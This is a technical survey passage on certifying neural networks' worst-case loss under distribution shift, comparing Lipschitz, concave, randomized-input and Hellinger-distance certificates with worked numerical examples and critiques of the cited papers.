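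The certificate can also be loose when the input space is unbounded. Suppose the only data point is 0 and the loss is zero up to x = 1, rises with slope 1 until x = 2, and then rises with slope 1/2 forever. The Lipschitz constant is 1, but the loss at x is never more than |x|/2, because the adversary must cross the flat stretch before reaching the steep one. At p = 1 the worst-case loss is therefore ε/2, half of the certificate at every radius ε.

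### Why products of layer norms overshoot

A small ReLU network computes the loss in the last example:

h(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ½·ReLU(x − 2)

The simplest way to bound the network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the norms of its layers, where a layer's norm is the most that its weights can stretch any vector. The first layer has weights (1, 1) and norm 1.41. The second has weights (1, −½) and norm 1.12. Their product is 1.58, so this method certifies an upper bound of 1.58ε, while the actual worst-case loss is 0.5ε.

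As with the earlier bound on L, the product of the layers' norms can be too large, because the layers need not all stretch the same vector the most and the product doesn't account for ReLUs that are off. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, but the product of their norms is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is over a million.

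Residual blocks, which add their input to their output, have a similar problem. Le and colleagues use the standard rule that such a block's Lipschitz constant is at most one plus that of its inner branch. For twelve stacked blocks whose branches each have a constant of 1, this gives a bound of 2¹², or 4,096.

Cross-entropy adds a factor of √2, because it can change by up to √2 times the Euclidean change in the scores. For a network with four layers of norm 3, the provable constant is 3⁴ × √2, or about 115. At a radius of 0.1, the certificate is more than 11, while a classifier that assigns equal probabilities to ten classes has a loss of 2.3.

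### The gradient approximation

The slope of the loss at the data points is much easier to compute than its steepest slope anywhere. Chu describes an approximation that Bartl and colleagues derived from it in 2021:

worst-case loss ≈ average loss + ε·(E_P‖∇ₓℓ(Z)‖^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

To first order, moving an input a distance t along its gradient raises the loss by t times the gradient's norm. Hölder's inequality then gives the largest average rise when the average of tᵖ is limited. At p = 2, this rise is εG, where G is the root mean square of the gradient norms from the section on training.

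The table applies the approximation to the logistic example at p = 2.

| Radius ε | Gradient approximation | True worst-case loss | Lipschitz certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0280 | 0.0280 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.0376 | 0.0413 | 0.427 |
| 1 | 0.133 | 1.14 | 4.03 |

The approximation is almost perfect at a radius of 0.01, but at a radius of 1 it is less than an eighth of the true value, because the slope at 0.9 doesn't reflect the steep region on the other side of the decision boundary. The approximation can also be too high when the loss flattens out shortly after the data point.

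At p = 1, the approximation can fail even for tiny radii. It assumes that a small radius limits the adversary to short moves, but the adversary can move a small fraction of the mass far at any positive radius. In the logistic example with unbounded inputs, the true worst-case loss rises with slope 4 from radius zero, while the gradient at the data point is 0.106.

### The concave certificate

Chu keeps the guarantee of the Lipschitz certificate but replaces the single number K with a function. The growth function Δ(z, t) is the largest rise in loss that an adversary can cause by moving the example z a distance of at most t. Let Δ_max(t) be the highest of these values over all examples in the data. Written as a function of transport cost u = tᵖ, it becomes

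f(u) = Δ_max(u^(1/p))

The least concave majorant of f, written C, is the lowest concave function that is nowhere below f. To picture it, stretch a string over the top of the graph. The certificate is the average loss plus C(ρ), and the proof has three steps:

1. Moving any example z to any z′ raises the loss by at most f(u), where u is the cost of the move, and therefore by at most C(u).
2. Average this inequality over a coupling of P and Q. The rise in the expected loss is at most the average of C(u).
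3. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average. The average cost is at most ρ and C never decreases, so the rise is at most C(ρ).

The proof does not require the loss to be convex, differentiable or Lipschitz. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant K, then C(ρ) is at most Kε, so the concave certificate is never worse than the Lipschitz one.

Chu also proves a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Here the adversary gives every example the same budget ρ. It picks one destination with a cost u of at least ρ, moves a fraction ρ/u of the example's mass there and leaves the rest in place. The best such choice raises that example's loss by

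S(ρ) = max over u ≥ ρ of ρ·Δ(z, u^(1/p))/u

S is the least star-shaped majorant of the example's growth function. A function on the positive axis is star-shaped if the region under its graph contains the line segment from the origin to each point on the graph. Every nonnegative concave function is star-shaped, so S never exceeds the growth function's concave majorant.

With a single data point, the concave certificate equals the worst-case loss. In the logistic example at ε = 0.1, both are 0.0413, and the star-shaped bound is 0.0400. The best adversary moves part of the mass by 0.06 and the rest by about 1.7. The star-shaped bound does not account for this split because it allows only one destination besides the starting point.

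The concave certificate can be much too high when there are several data points, because it treats every point as if it were the most vulnerable one. In the example from the first section, the data points are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the classifier errs on inputs of 5 or more. The most vulnerable point is 4, which becomes an error when moved a squared distance of 1.

| Budget ρ (p = 2) | Star-shaped lower bound | True worst-case error | Concave certificate |
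|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.9% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 35.6% | 43.75% | 100% |

The certificate is exact up to a budget of 0.25, which is just enough to move all the mass at 4. Beyond that, the adversary has to move examples farther from the boundary, but the certificate keeps rising as if they were just as close.

Duality makes the cause precise. A line of slope γ lies above f exactly when its height at zero is at least the largest value of φ_γ(z) − ℓ(z) over the data. Since C is the lower envelope of such lines, the concave certificate equals

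average loss + min over γ ≥ 0 of {γρ + max over the data of [φ_γ(z) − ℓ(z)]}

The concave certificate uses the maximum of φ_γ(z) − ℓ(z) where the exact dual formula uses the average, so it can never be tighter than the dual bound with exact surrogates at the best γ. It is useful when those surrogates are too hard to compute, because a developer can bound the growth function without solving any inner problem.

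A bound on the loss's growth is also useful when the loss has no Lipschitz constant. Chu considers predicting a number y with a linear function w·x, where the loss is |y − w·x|^α and only the inputs can move. By the growth condition given earlier, the worst-case loss is finite exactly when α is at most p. For α = 1/2, the loss is infinitely steep at zero error, so the Lipschitz certificate is infinite. But if w has norm 1, moving inputs by an average distance of 0.01 can raise the average loss by at most √0.01 = 0.1.

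### Growth limits for single layers

For a deep network even the growth function is too hard to compute exactly, so Chu bounds it layer by layer. An adversarial score of a layer is a concave, nondecreasing function F such that moving the layer's input by t changes its output by at most F(t). Composing these scores in order, from the first layer through the loss, gives a score for the whole network. The average loss plus this score at ε is a certificate for every order p.

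A linear layer's score is ‖W‖t, where ‖W‖ is the layer's norm. The benefit comes from activation functions that level off. The table lists three activations for a single unit, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Activation | Score F(t) | t = 0.1 | t = 1 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | t | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 4 × sigmoid | 4·tanh(t/4) | 0.10 | 0.98 | 3.95 |
| tanh | 2·tanh(t/2) | 0.10 | 0.92 | 2.00 |

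The Lipschitz certificate treats the three alike, although a tanh unit's output can change by at most 2, however much its input changes.

The score does not improve the bound for ReLU networks. ReLU and linear layers both have linear scores, so composing them gives the product of layer norms again. For tanh networks, the improvement shrinks as layers get wider. With Euclidean distance, n tanh units have a joint score of 2√n·tanh(t/(2√n)). For 1,024 units and t = 10 this is 9.9, almost the same as the 10 for ReLU, because the adversary can spread the change across so many units that none of them levels off.

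Two of the listed Lipschitz constants need correcting before applying the method to a classifier. Chu gives softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the same constant as the sigmoid, whose output changes by at most a quarter of the change in its input. Near two equal scores, softmax's output can change by half of the change in its input. The January 2026 version of the paper also lists a constant of 1 for the logarithm of softmax, but for cross-entropy with Euclidean distance the constant is √2. A bound computed with either incorrect constant could fall below the worst-case loss. Using the correct constants fixes this but gives a somewhat higher bound.

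### Chu's two experiments

Chu's first experiment, a regression task, used 1,000 random locations from Madrid's road network and the shortest travel time from each to the city centre. Chu trained a network with two layers of 16 tanh units to predict this time from a location's two coordinates, using absolute error as the loss. Chu then compared the adversarial score with the Lipschitz certificate and the gradient approximation, both during training at ε = 0.001 and on the trained networks for radii from 0 to 0.001.

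All three numbers rose as the training loss fell, so the network became more sensitive as it fitted the data better. The adversarial score stayed below the Lipschitz certificate at all radii and fluctuated less during training than the gradient approximation. It rose steeply at first and then levelled off, as expected with tanh units. Chu shows the values only as curves.

The setup allowed the adversary to change travel times as well as locations, and changing a travel time by one unit counted only 0.0001 toward the radius. At a radius of 0.001, the adversary could move every recorded time 10 units away from the prediction without changing the locations, so any valid bound on the rise in loss must be at least 10. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to image classifiers, where labels stay fixed. Chu also compared the bounds only with one another, so the experiment doesn't show how close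 the score comes to the true worst case.

The second experiment used MNIST to test a different prediction. Chu derives limits on how much adversarial training can widen the gap between training and test performance, and these limits do not grow with the network's width or depth. Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 images with single-step attacks. The standard network had four layers, a width of 1,024 and 784 input pixels. Chu varied the width, the depth (2, 4 or 6 layers) and the input size (196, 784 or 3,136 pixels), with ten runs for each attack radius.

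Wider and deeper networks did not have much larger gaps between training and test accuracy. Networks with 196-pixel inputs had a larger gap than those with 3,136-pixel inputs. This may be partly because enlarging a picture from 14 × 14 to 56 × 56 pixels roughly quadruples its Euclidean length, so an attack of the same Euclidean radius is smaller relative to the image. The experiment did not measure a certificate on worst-case loss, and no experiment has yet tested how tight the concave certificate is on a trained classifier.

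### Activation patterns in ReLU networks

ReLU networks need a different approach, based on their geometry. At a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. Inputs that share the same on-off pattern form a region in which the scores are linear functions of the input. The matrix J of the scores' slopes is the product of the weight matrices after removing the units that are off.

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Le and colleagues used these regions to bound the worst-case loss from both sides. For cross-entropy, Euclidean distance, p = 1 and unlimited inputs, they state that

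average loss + aε ≤ worst-case loss ≤ average loss + bε

The upper slope b is √2 times the largest norm of J over all activation patterns. A straight line between two inputs crosses a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores change at a rate no greater than this norm. The bound accounts for which units can be on together and how the layers align, so it is at most √2 times the product of the layer norms.

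The lower slope a depends only on regions that contain an infinite ray. Along such a ray every score changes at a constant rate, and a is the fastest rate at which a wrong label's score can gain on the true label's. Far out on the ray, cross-entropy rises at nearly the same rate. Le and colleagues take one of the N training examples with that true label and move a fraction Nε/D of its mass a distance D along the ray. The transport cost is exactly ε, and the average loss rises by about aε.

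The network h from above shows both slopes. Let the wrong label's score be h(x)/2 and the true label's be −h(x)/2, and let the loss be the first minus the second, a margin loss that the theorem also covers. The loss is then h(x), with slopes of 0, 1 and 1/2 in its three regions. The largest is 1, so b = 1. The region with slope 1 ends at x = 2, so only the other two contain an endless ray, and the larger of their slopes gives a = 1/2. The true slope is 1/2, so here the lower bound is exact and the upper bound is twice the true value.

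The two slopes are equal if the region with the largest norm extends infinitely in its own steepest direction and the most amplified change is an increase in the wrong class's score relative to the true class's score. A trained network is not guaranteed to meet these conditions.

For images, only the upper bound applies. With 60,000 examples and ε = 0.1, the construction behind the lower bound requires a distance of at least 6,000, but two valid MNIST images are at most 28 apart. A certificate needs only the upper bound, but computing b requires finding the maximum over all patterns. A network with 100 hidden units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ of them, although many may never occur. Le and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Jordan and Dimakis that computes the exact Lipschitz constant within a chosen region for a broad class of ReLU networks. In their experiments, Le and colleagues measured accuracy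 under attack and did not compute b for the networks they tested. They removed both bounds from the October 2026 version, which has a new title and focuses on classification error and attacks.

### A lower bound that fails for smooth networks

The February version of Le and colleagues' paper also extends the two-sided bound to networks with smooth activations. The upper bound is the Lipschitz certificate. For the lower bound, they state that the ReLU proof carries over unchanged, with *a* as the highest rate of change of the loss at any point in any direction, but this cannot be true in general.

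Suppose the true label's score is tanh(5x) and the other label's score is −tanh(5x). Both scores lie between −1 and 1, so the cross-entropy loss never exceeds log(1 + e²), or about 2.13. At x = 0, the loss has a slope of magnitude 5. For a single data point at x = 1, where the loss is 0.13, the stated lower bound at ε = 1 would be at least 5.13. No distribution can have an average loss that high, because the loss is at most 2.13 at every input.

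The ReLU proof works because the slope is constant along a ray inside an unbounded region. A smooth network may be steep at one point and flat everywhere beyond it. Elsewhere, Le and colleagues describe the smooth case using slopes far out along a ray. Defining a as the limit of those slopes removes the contradiction, but a is then zero for such a network and the lower bound is just the average loss.

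Activations such as GELU and SiLU approach the ReLU for large inputs, so the loss of a network made only of linear layers and these activations may keep a positive slope there. Many transformers have bounded loss because they apply layer normalization just before computing the scores. Layer normalization limits the length of its output, which limits the scores and therefore the loss. For any network with bounded loss, the worst-case loss levels off at large radii while the Lipschitz certificate keeps rising. A user who can prove a maximum loss M can replace the certificate with M wherever the certificate is higher.

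### Networks with one hidden layer

The search over activation patterns is easier with one hidden layer. Suppose unit j has input weights w_j and output weight a_j, and s_j is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The slope of the output is then the sum of s_j·a_j·w_j over all units. The Lipschitz constant is at most the largest length of this vector over all choices of zeros and ones. For the network h, the four choices give lengths 0, 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the bound is 1, compared with 1.58 from the layer norms.

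The squared length is a quadratic function of the s_j. Maximizing such a function over zeros and ones is hard in general, but semidefinite programming gives an upper bound. This method replaces the products s_i·s_j with the entries of a matrix and drops the requirement that those entries come from zeros and ones. For 100 hidden units, the matrix has about 10,000 entries, which is manageable, while there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of zeros and ones.

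Wang and colleagues use a similar matrix optimization for a distributional certificate. Their training objective, the average loss plus a regularizer, is an upper bound on the robust surrogate of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network. They compute the regularizer by solving a low-rank problem with the Burer–Monteiro method, which writes a large matrix as the product of a thin matrix and its transpose. This saves memory and time but makes the problem nonconvex.

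If the low-rank problem is a maximization, as in the semidefinite bound above, a solver that stops at a local maximum below the global one returns a regularizer that is too small. The computed bound could then fall below the worst-case loss, as can happen when a search for the worst perturbation is unfinished. A dual solution of the matrix problem would prevent this, because its value is an upper bound even before the solver has converged.

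Wang and colleagues' certificate covers several classes but keeps the output weights fixed, so training changes only the hidden layer. Their analysis of the training algorithm applies only to two classes, a margin loss and data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. They tested the method on two-class tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used all ten MNIST digits to check that the objective remains trainable with more classes.

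For regression, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks* (Pallage and Lesage-Landry, 2024) gives an exact reformulation of the robust training problem that standard solvers can handle. It builds on Pilanci and Ergen's 2020 finding that training a one-hidden-layer ReLU network is equivalent to a convex problem. On a fixed training set, each unit is on for some examples and off for the others. Once this pattern is fixed, the prediction is linear in the weights, so the convex problem can assign separate weights to each pattern. The paper combines this convex problem with the formula that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derived for Wasserstein balls at p = 1. Because the reformulated problem is convex, a solver reaches the global minimum.

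The method is meant for settings such as power grids, where an operator may need thousands of separate models and cannot tune each one by hand. Its main application is predicting the hourly energy use of non-residential buildings. The training problem can also enforce convex physical constraints on the predictions. After training, a second optimization program, with binary variables for the ReLUs, evaluates how stable the network is.

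Pallage and Lesage-Landry's guarantee applies to the error in a predicted number, so it does not bound a classifier's cross-entropy. Their convex formulation also requires a single hidden layer. For shallow classifiers, Wang and colleagues give an upper bound but do not claim that it is exact.

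## Certificates that need no knowledge of the network

The bounds above depend on a proven limit on the network's slope or curvature, and for large networks such limits are usually too high to be useful. Two methods published in 2022 do not need these limits. One adds random noise to every input, so the proof can use the known properties of the noise. The other needs only the mean and variance of the network's losses on sample data. Both can certify the error rate directly, whereas the dual certificate of Sinha and colleagues needs a smooth loss.

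### Randomized inputs

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, replace each input x with a random copy before the network classifies it, for example by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel. Their proof uses total variation to compare the distributions of two inputs' random copies. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

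Suppose the noise distributions around any two inputs at distance t have a total variation of at most ψ(t), where ψ is a concave function that never decreases. Then for every distribution within a radius ε of the original at order p = 1, the randomized classifier's accuracy differs from its original accuracy by at most ψ(ε). The proof has three steps:

1. Take a coupling of the two distributions with an average distance of at most ε. It pairs each original input with a shifted input that has the same label.
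2. For one such pair, the randomized classifier's accuracy is the probability that the random copy lands among the inputs the network labels correctly. Moving from one input of the pair to the other changes this probability by at most the total variation, and therefore by at most ψ of their distance.
3. Average over all pairs. As in the concave certificate of Chu, Jensen's inequality limits the average change to ψ(ε).

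The network matters only in the second step, as a set of correctly labelled inputs, and the bound holds for every such set.

For Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance,

ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, Φ(0.25) is 0.599, so accuracy falls by at most 19.7 percentage points. For small radii the limit is about 0.4ε/σ, so doubling the noise halves it.

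A user computes the certificate by classifying one random copy of each labelled example, taking a lower confidence limit on the accuracy and subtracting ψ(ε). The certificate holds for the population without covering numbers, because the user estimates only the accuracy of one fixed classifier. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence, which took about 25 seconds for each network. The confidence formula assumes independent examples, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so most of these samples presumably reuse an image with new noise. With one copy of each test image, the allowance for sampling error would be about 1 percentage point instead of 0.3.

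### The price of the noise

The logistic example, with its decision boundary at 0 and its one positive data point at 0.9, shows how the noise affects a classifier. The table gives error rates at p = 1, and the randomized version uses noise with standard deviation 1.

| Radius ε | Worst-case error without noise | Worst-case error with noise | Certificate with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
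| 0.1 | 11.1% | 22.0% | 22.4% |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 54.7% | 56.7% |

The certificate is never more than about two points above the true worst case. But the noise makes the classifier wrong 18% of the time on unshifted data, so randomization helps only for larger shifts.

The guarantee applies to the randomized classifier, which may give the same image different labels on different occasions. It does not cover the original network or ensure that any particular prediction is stable. The certificate is useful only if the network is accurate on noisy images, so developers usually have to train with noise as well. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically has a length of about 14.

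### Certified color shifts

The noise can also be added to the parameters of an image transformation instead of to the pixels. For a color shift, Kumar and colleagues multiply each of the red, green and blue channels by 2 raised to its own parameter, then rescale the image so that its highest value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest parameter vector that turns one into the other, or infinite if none does.

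This works for any family of transformations in which applying two in sequence is equivalent to applying one whose parameter vector is the sum of theirs. The noise around a transformed image is then the noise around the original, shifted in parameter space. The Gaussian formula therefore still applies, with three dimensions of noise instead of 3,072.

Kumar and colleagues tested a ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The table lists noise levels from their experiments.

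| Shift | Noise in training | Noise at test time | Largest drop at ε = 1 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Gaussian, σ = 0.8 | Gaussian, σ = 10 | 4.0 points | given as curves |
| Color | Gaussian, σ = 0.8 | one random channel kept | 0 | 87.1% at any distance |
| Hue | rotation up to 180° | rotation up to 180° | 0 | 87.9% at any distance |
| Brightness and saturation | level 8 | uniform from 0 to 12 | 8.3 points | given as curves |

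The two certificates that hold at any distance work by discarding information. A uniformly random rotation of the hue circle gives the same distribution of images whatever the original hue was, so a hue shift cannot affect the randomized classifier. These two percentages are therefore also the classifier's accuracy on unshifted images, apart from the small allowance for sampling error. Gaussian color noise with σ = 10 often leaves only one channel visible after rescaling, because the factors for two channels typically differ by more than 700 to 1.

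The certified accuracy was often higher than an ordinary network's accuracy under random shifts of the same size. For small shifts, it was also close to the measured accuracy of a network trained with the noise but tested without it. So for these random shifts, most of the practical benefit comes from training with noise, while randomizing the input at test time provides the guarantee. Kumar, Levine and colleagues found similar trends for a smaller network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers (*Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, 2023).

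For adversarial shifts, they added Gaussian noise to the pixels, at the same level in training and testing. The certified accuracy was far higher than the accuracy of an undefended network under an attack that skips the images needing the largest perturbations. This shows that the certificate is not trivial, but undefended networks are so fragile that a network trained against attacks would have been a harder comparison.

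The theorem also limits how much accuracy a classifier can lose when its training data are shifted. Some methods add small perturbations to published images so that a network trained on them scores well on similarly perturbed images but badly on clean ones. If the perturbations average at most ε in length, the randomized classifier's accuracies on perturbed and clean images can differ by at most ψ(ε). In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the two accuracies stayed close even for large perturbations, but the randomization noise reduced both substantially.

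All these guarantees cover only shifts within the chosen family of transformations. For example, a new camera may change an image's colors and also blur it slightly. No color parameters reproduce the blur, so the color distance is infinite and the color certificate gives no guarantee.

### Bounding the loss from its mean and variance

Weber, Li and colleagues took the other approach in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*. They measure a shift by the Hellinger distance H, which depends on the overlap of two distributions with densities p and q:

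H² = 1 − a, where the overlap a is the integral of √(p(z)q(z))

H is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they share no examples. The loss must lie between 0 and a known maximum M, but it does not have to be continuous. The argument treats functions as vectors:

1. The functions √p and √q are vectors of length 1, because each density integrates to 1. Their inner product is a.
2. Let g = M − ℓ be the amount by which the loss falls short of its maximum. The inner product of √p and g√p is the average of g under P.
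3. The pairwise inner products of √q, √p and g√p form a 3 × 3 table called a Gram matrix, whose determinant is never negative. The only unknown entry is the inner product of √q and g√p. The determinant is a quadratic function of this entry that opens downward, so the entry must lie between the two roots.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that entry is at most the average of g under P times the average of g under Q. The lower root therefore gives a lower limit on the average of g under Q, and so an upper limit on the loss.

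With μ as the mean and v as the variance of the loss under P, the result is

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ M − (a(M − μ) − √((1 − a²)v))²/(M − μ)

for every Q with an overlap of at least a, provided that the expression inside the square is not negative. The variance matters because an adversary who reweights examples gains only if their losses differ. Even with zero variance the bound exceeds μ, because a share 1 − a² of the new distribution may consist of unseen examples with the maximum loss.

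For the error rate, M = 1 and the variance follows from the mean. The table applies the formula to three classifiers.

| Error on the original data | Certificate at H = 0.1 | At H = 0.3 | At H = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 25.4% | 53.7% |
| 5% | 12.9% | 36.9% | 66.0% |
| 20% | 32.4% | 60.5% | 85.9% |

These values are exact worst cases over the Hellinger ball. An adversary reaches them by giving more weight to the misclassified examples and less to the others.

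In practice the user has to estimate the mean and variance from a sample. Weber and colleagues do this with concentration inequalities at 99% confidence. As printed, their finite-sample formula reduces to the sample average at H = 0, which cannot be an upper bound with that confidence. The formula seems to omit the allowance for sampling error in the mean, which is about 1.6 percentage points for 10,000 examples and M = 1.

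For error rates, a simpler method avoids the problem by using an upper confidence limit for the original error in the formula. With 500 errors in 10,000 examples, this raises the certificate at H = 0.1 from 12.9% to 13.7%.

### Label drift and colored digits

Because the method needs only the network's losses, Weber and colleagues could apply it to an EfficientNet-B7 on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset and to the language models BERT and DeBERTa. They report the first certificates of this kind for ImageNet that are low enough to be informative.

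Hellinger balls, unlike the Wasserstein balls above, contain distributions with different class shares. If the examples within each class stay the same, H depends only on the old and new shares. For example, when the share of sick patients in a clinic rises from 10% to 20%, H is 0.10. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random class mixes for CIFAR-10 and for Yelp reviews, some with classes removed or new ones added. All the measured errors lay between the lower and upper certificates, clearly away from both.

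Some of this gap is inherent in the method. In the clinic example, suppose the classifier's original error is 5%, all of it on sick patients. Doubling the share of sick patients raises the error to 10%, the most this shift can cause for any classifier with an original error of 5%. The certificate is 12.9% because the ball also contains shifts that change which patients appear within each class.

A user who knows the new class shares can reweight the measured errors instead of assuming a worst case. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this on a collection of user requests, for systems that may decline to answer. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the precision of the old policy fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting could not correct for a change in the relation between requests and correct answers. Fresh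 labels helped when that change was small, but the system again answered far fewer requests.

To test the certificates under covariate drift, a change in the inputs, Weber and colleagues colored the MNIST digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red in the training data and swapped the colors in the test data. The classifier learned to rely on color, so it was perfect on the training data and failed on the test data. They then mixed the two sets in varying proportions and found the certificates quite tight.

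The experiment is the best possible case for this bound because the network misclassified every new image, as the certificate in effect assumes. If 10% of the digits have swapped colors, a classifier that relies entirely on color has an error of 10%. The overlap is √0.9, so for a classifier with no errors on the original data, the formula also gives 1 − 0.9 = 10%.

If a classifier has an original error of 5% and 10% of the images are new, the certificate bounds its error at 27.1%. Counting every new image as an error gives a bound of 14.5%. The certificate is higher because it must also cover reweightings of the original images that are equally far from the original distribution.

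Weber and colleagues also compared their Hellinger certificate with the dual certificate of Sinha and colleagues. The data were two Gaussian clouds in the plane, and the shift moved every point by the same vector, so the Hellinger and Wasserstein distances were both known exactly. The dual certificate quickly became useless as the shift grew, and it loosened as the network became wider or deeper. The Hellinger certificate hardly depended on the network's size.

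This confirms that provable curvature limits are the weak point of the dual certificate. But the comparison favours the Hellinger distance because the clouds are wide relative to the shift. If the data have standard deviation s along a shift of length t, then H² = 1 − exp(−t²/(8s²)). A shift of 0.5 gives H = 0.18 when s = 1, as in the experiment, but H = 0.98 when s = 0.1. Images vary very little in most pixel directions, so even a faint change can bring H close to 1.

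*C-RAG* (2024) applies the bound to language models that look up documents before answering, where computing a Lipschitz constant would be impractical. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) extends Hellinger certificates to fairness. It also notes that H² is at most the total variation, so a Hellinger certificate covers total-variation balls too. For error rates, however, the resulting bound is looser than necessary. A total variation of 0.01 allows H = 0.1, which gives a certificate of 12.9% for the classifier with 5% errors. By the definition of total variation, such a shift can raise the error by at most one percentage point, to 6%.

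### Which distance suits a real shift

Kumar and colleagues (2023) criticize the Hellinger certificate, arguing that data from outside the original distribution by definition do not overlap with it, so the Hellinger distance is always at its maximum of 1. This is true of a new camera that alters every image, but not of a change in class shares, where the overlap can be nearly complete.

A Hellinger ball allows a limited share of examples that are impossible under the original distribution, at most 2% at H = 0.1 and 44% at H = 0.5. *3D-Learning* (2026) objects to divergences in general because they rule out such examples, but this objection applies to Kullback–Leibler balls, not Hellinger balls.

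Wasserstein balls handle new examples better, but the bound depends on how the user measures distance between images. Suppose all the red values in a CIFAR-10 image are 0.5, and a change of lighting halves them. This changes 1,024 numbers by 0.25 each, for a Euclidean distance of 8. At that radius, even with pixel noise of σ = 1, the bound allows accuracy to fall by more than 99 points. In the color distance of Kumar and colleagues, the same change measures at most 1, and with color noise of σ = 10 the bound limits the drop to 4 points. The image is still easy to recognize, so pixel distance greatly exaggerates this shift.

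| | Dual certificate | Randomized inputs | Hellinger certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required knowledge of the network | limit on curvature | none | none |
| Classifier covered | trained network | randomized version | trained network |
| New inputs | all, if the average move is small | all, within the chosen transformations | a limited share, however different |
| Changed class shares | not covered | not covered | covered |
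| Changed labels | not covered | not covered | a limited share |

Users also need to know how large the shift is. If only the class shares have changed, they can measure the shift by counting the examples in each class. For general changes in the inputs, Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem. Unlabelled data from the new source can reveal a change in the inputs but not a change in how the inputs relate to the labels. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore assumes that this relation stays fixed and derives a bound from a Wasserstein radius and a verified Lipschitz constant.

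*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) raises the same objection to divergences and adds that Wasserstein problems are hard to solve. Like *3D-Learning*, it uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce realistic distributions with high loss. This may help with training, but it does not yield a certificate because the search is not proven to find the worst case.

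### Certificates for natural variation

Recent certificates for natural changes mostly cover individual images. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) shapes the noise around an image according to how its 500 nearest neighbours differ from one another. The noise is strong in directions where real images vary and weak elsewhere, so the certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

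A smile detector was certified on 100 test images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. At noise level 0.5, the certified accuracy was 92% with shaped noise and 45% with ordinary noise. The networks had not been trained on noisy images, which puts ordinary noise at a disadvantage, and the same noise level means different amounts of noise in the two methods.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee keeps the noise fixed while the image changes. In use, the system receives only the changed image and would choose the noise from that image's neighbours. Extending the method to distributions would therefore require a limit on how much the noise differs between nearby images.

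Another approach learns the shift from examples. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a test problem that joins an image generator to an MNIST classifier. The generator takes a clean image and a short code and produces a sheared version. A verifier tries to prove that the classifier labels the sheared image correctly for every code within a small ball. The verifier needs full access to the network, unlike the two black-box methods, and its proof covers only images the generator can produce.

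*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the verifier certified 76 of 100 correctly classified images against such learned shears at size 0.1, but only 4 at size 0.2. Each proof attempt was limited to 20 minutes, so some of the uncertified images may also be robust.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* tested guarantees for whole distributions on ImageNet images with artificial corruptions such as noise. Each guarantee states how often the predicted sets of labels should contain the true label. A standard method that ignores shift produced sets that contained the true label 87% of the time under the mildest Gaussian noise and 50% under the strongest. A version with the same allowance for shift at every severity met its guarantee in nearly all trials at low severity but not at high severity, probably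 because the stronger corruptions exceeded the shift the allowance was meant to cover.

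## Attacks that bound the worst case from below

An attack bounds the worst case from below, so it limits how loose a certificate can be. Suppose a certificate proves that a classifier's error rate stays below 60%, and an attack at the same radius produces an error rate of 45%. The worst-case error then lies between 45% and 60%, so the certificate is at most 15 points too high. Verifying the lower limit requires no assumptions about the network, only checking that the shifted distribution lies in the ball and counting the errors.

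### What a pointwise attack misses

Suppose a classifier correctly labels four equally weighted points at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 from its decision boundary, and points on the boundary count as errors. A pointwise attack that can move each point by at most 0.1 can bring only the nearest one to the boundary, so it finds an error rate of 25%.

An adversary with an average budget of 0.1 (p = 1) can do much more:

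1. Moving the nearest point to the boundary uses 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 of the budget.
2. Moving the next point uses 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which leaves 0.025.
3. Moving all of the third point would take 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, so the adversary moves a quarter of its mass.

The error rate is 25% + 25% + 6.25% = 56.25%. This is a fractional knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be cut. The best method is to start with the goods that have the most value per unit of weight. All four points are worth the same here, so the adversary starts with the closest.

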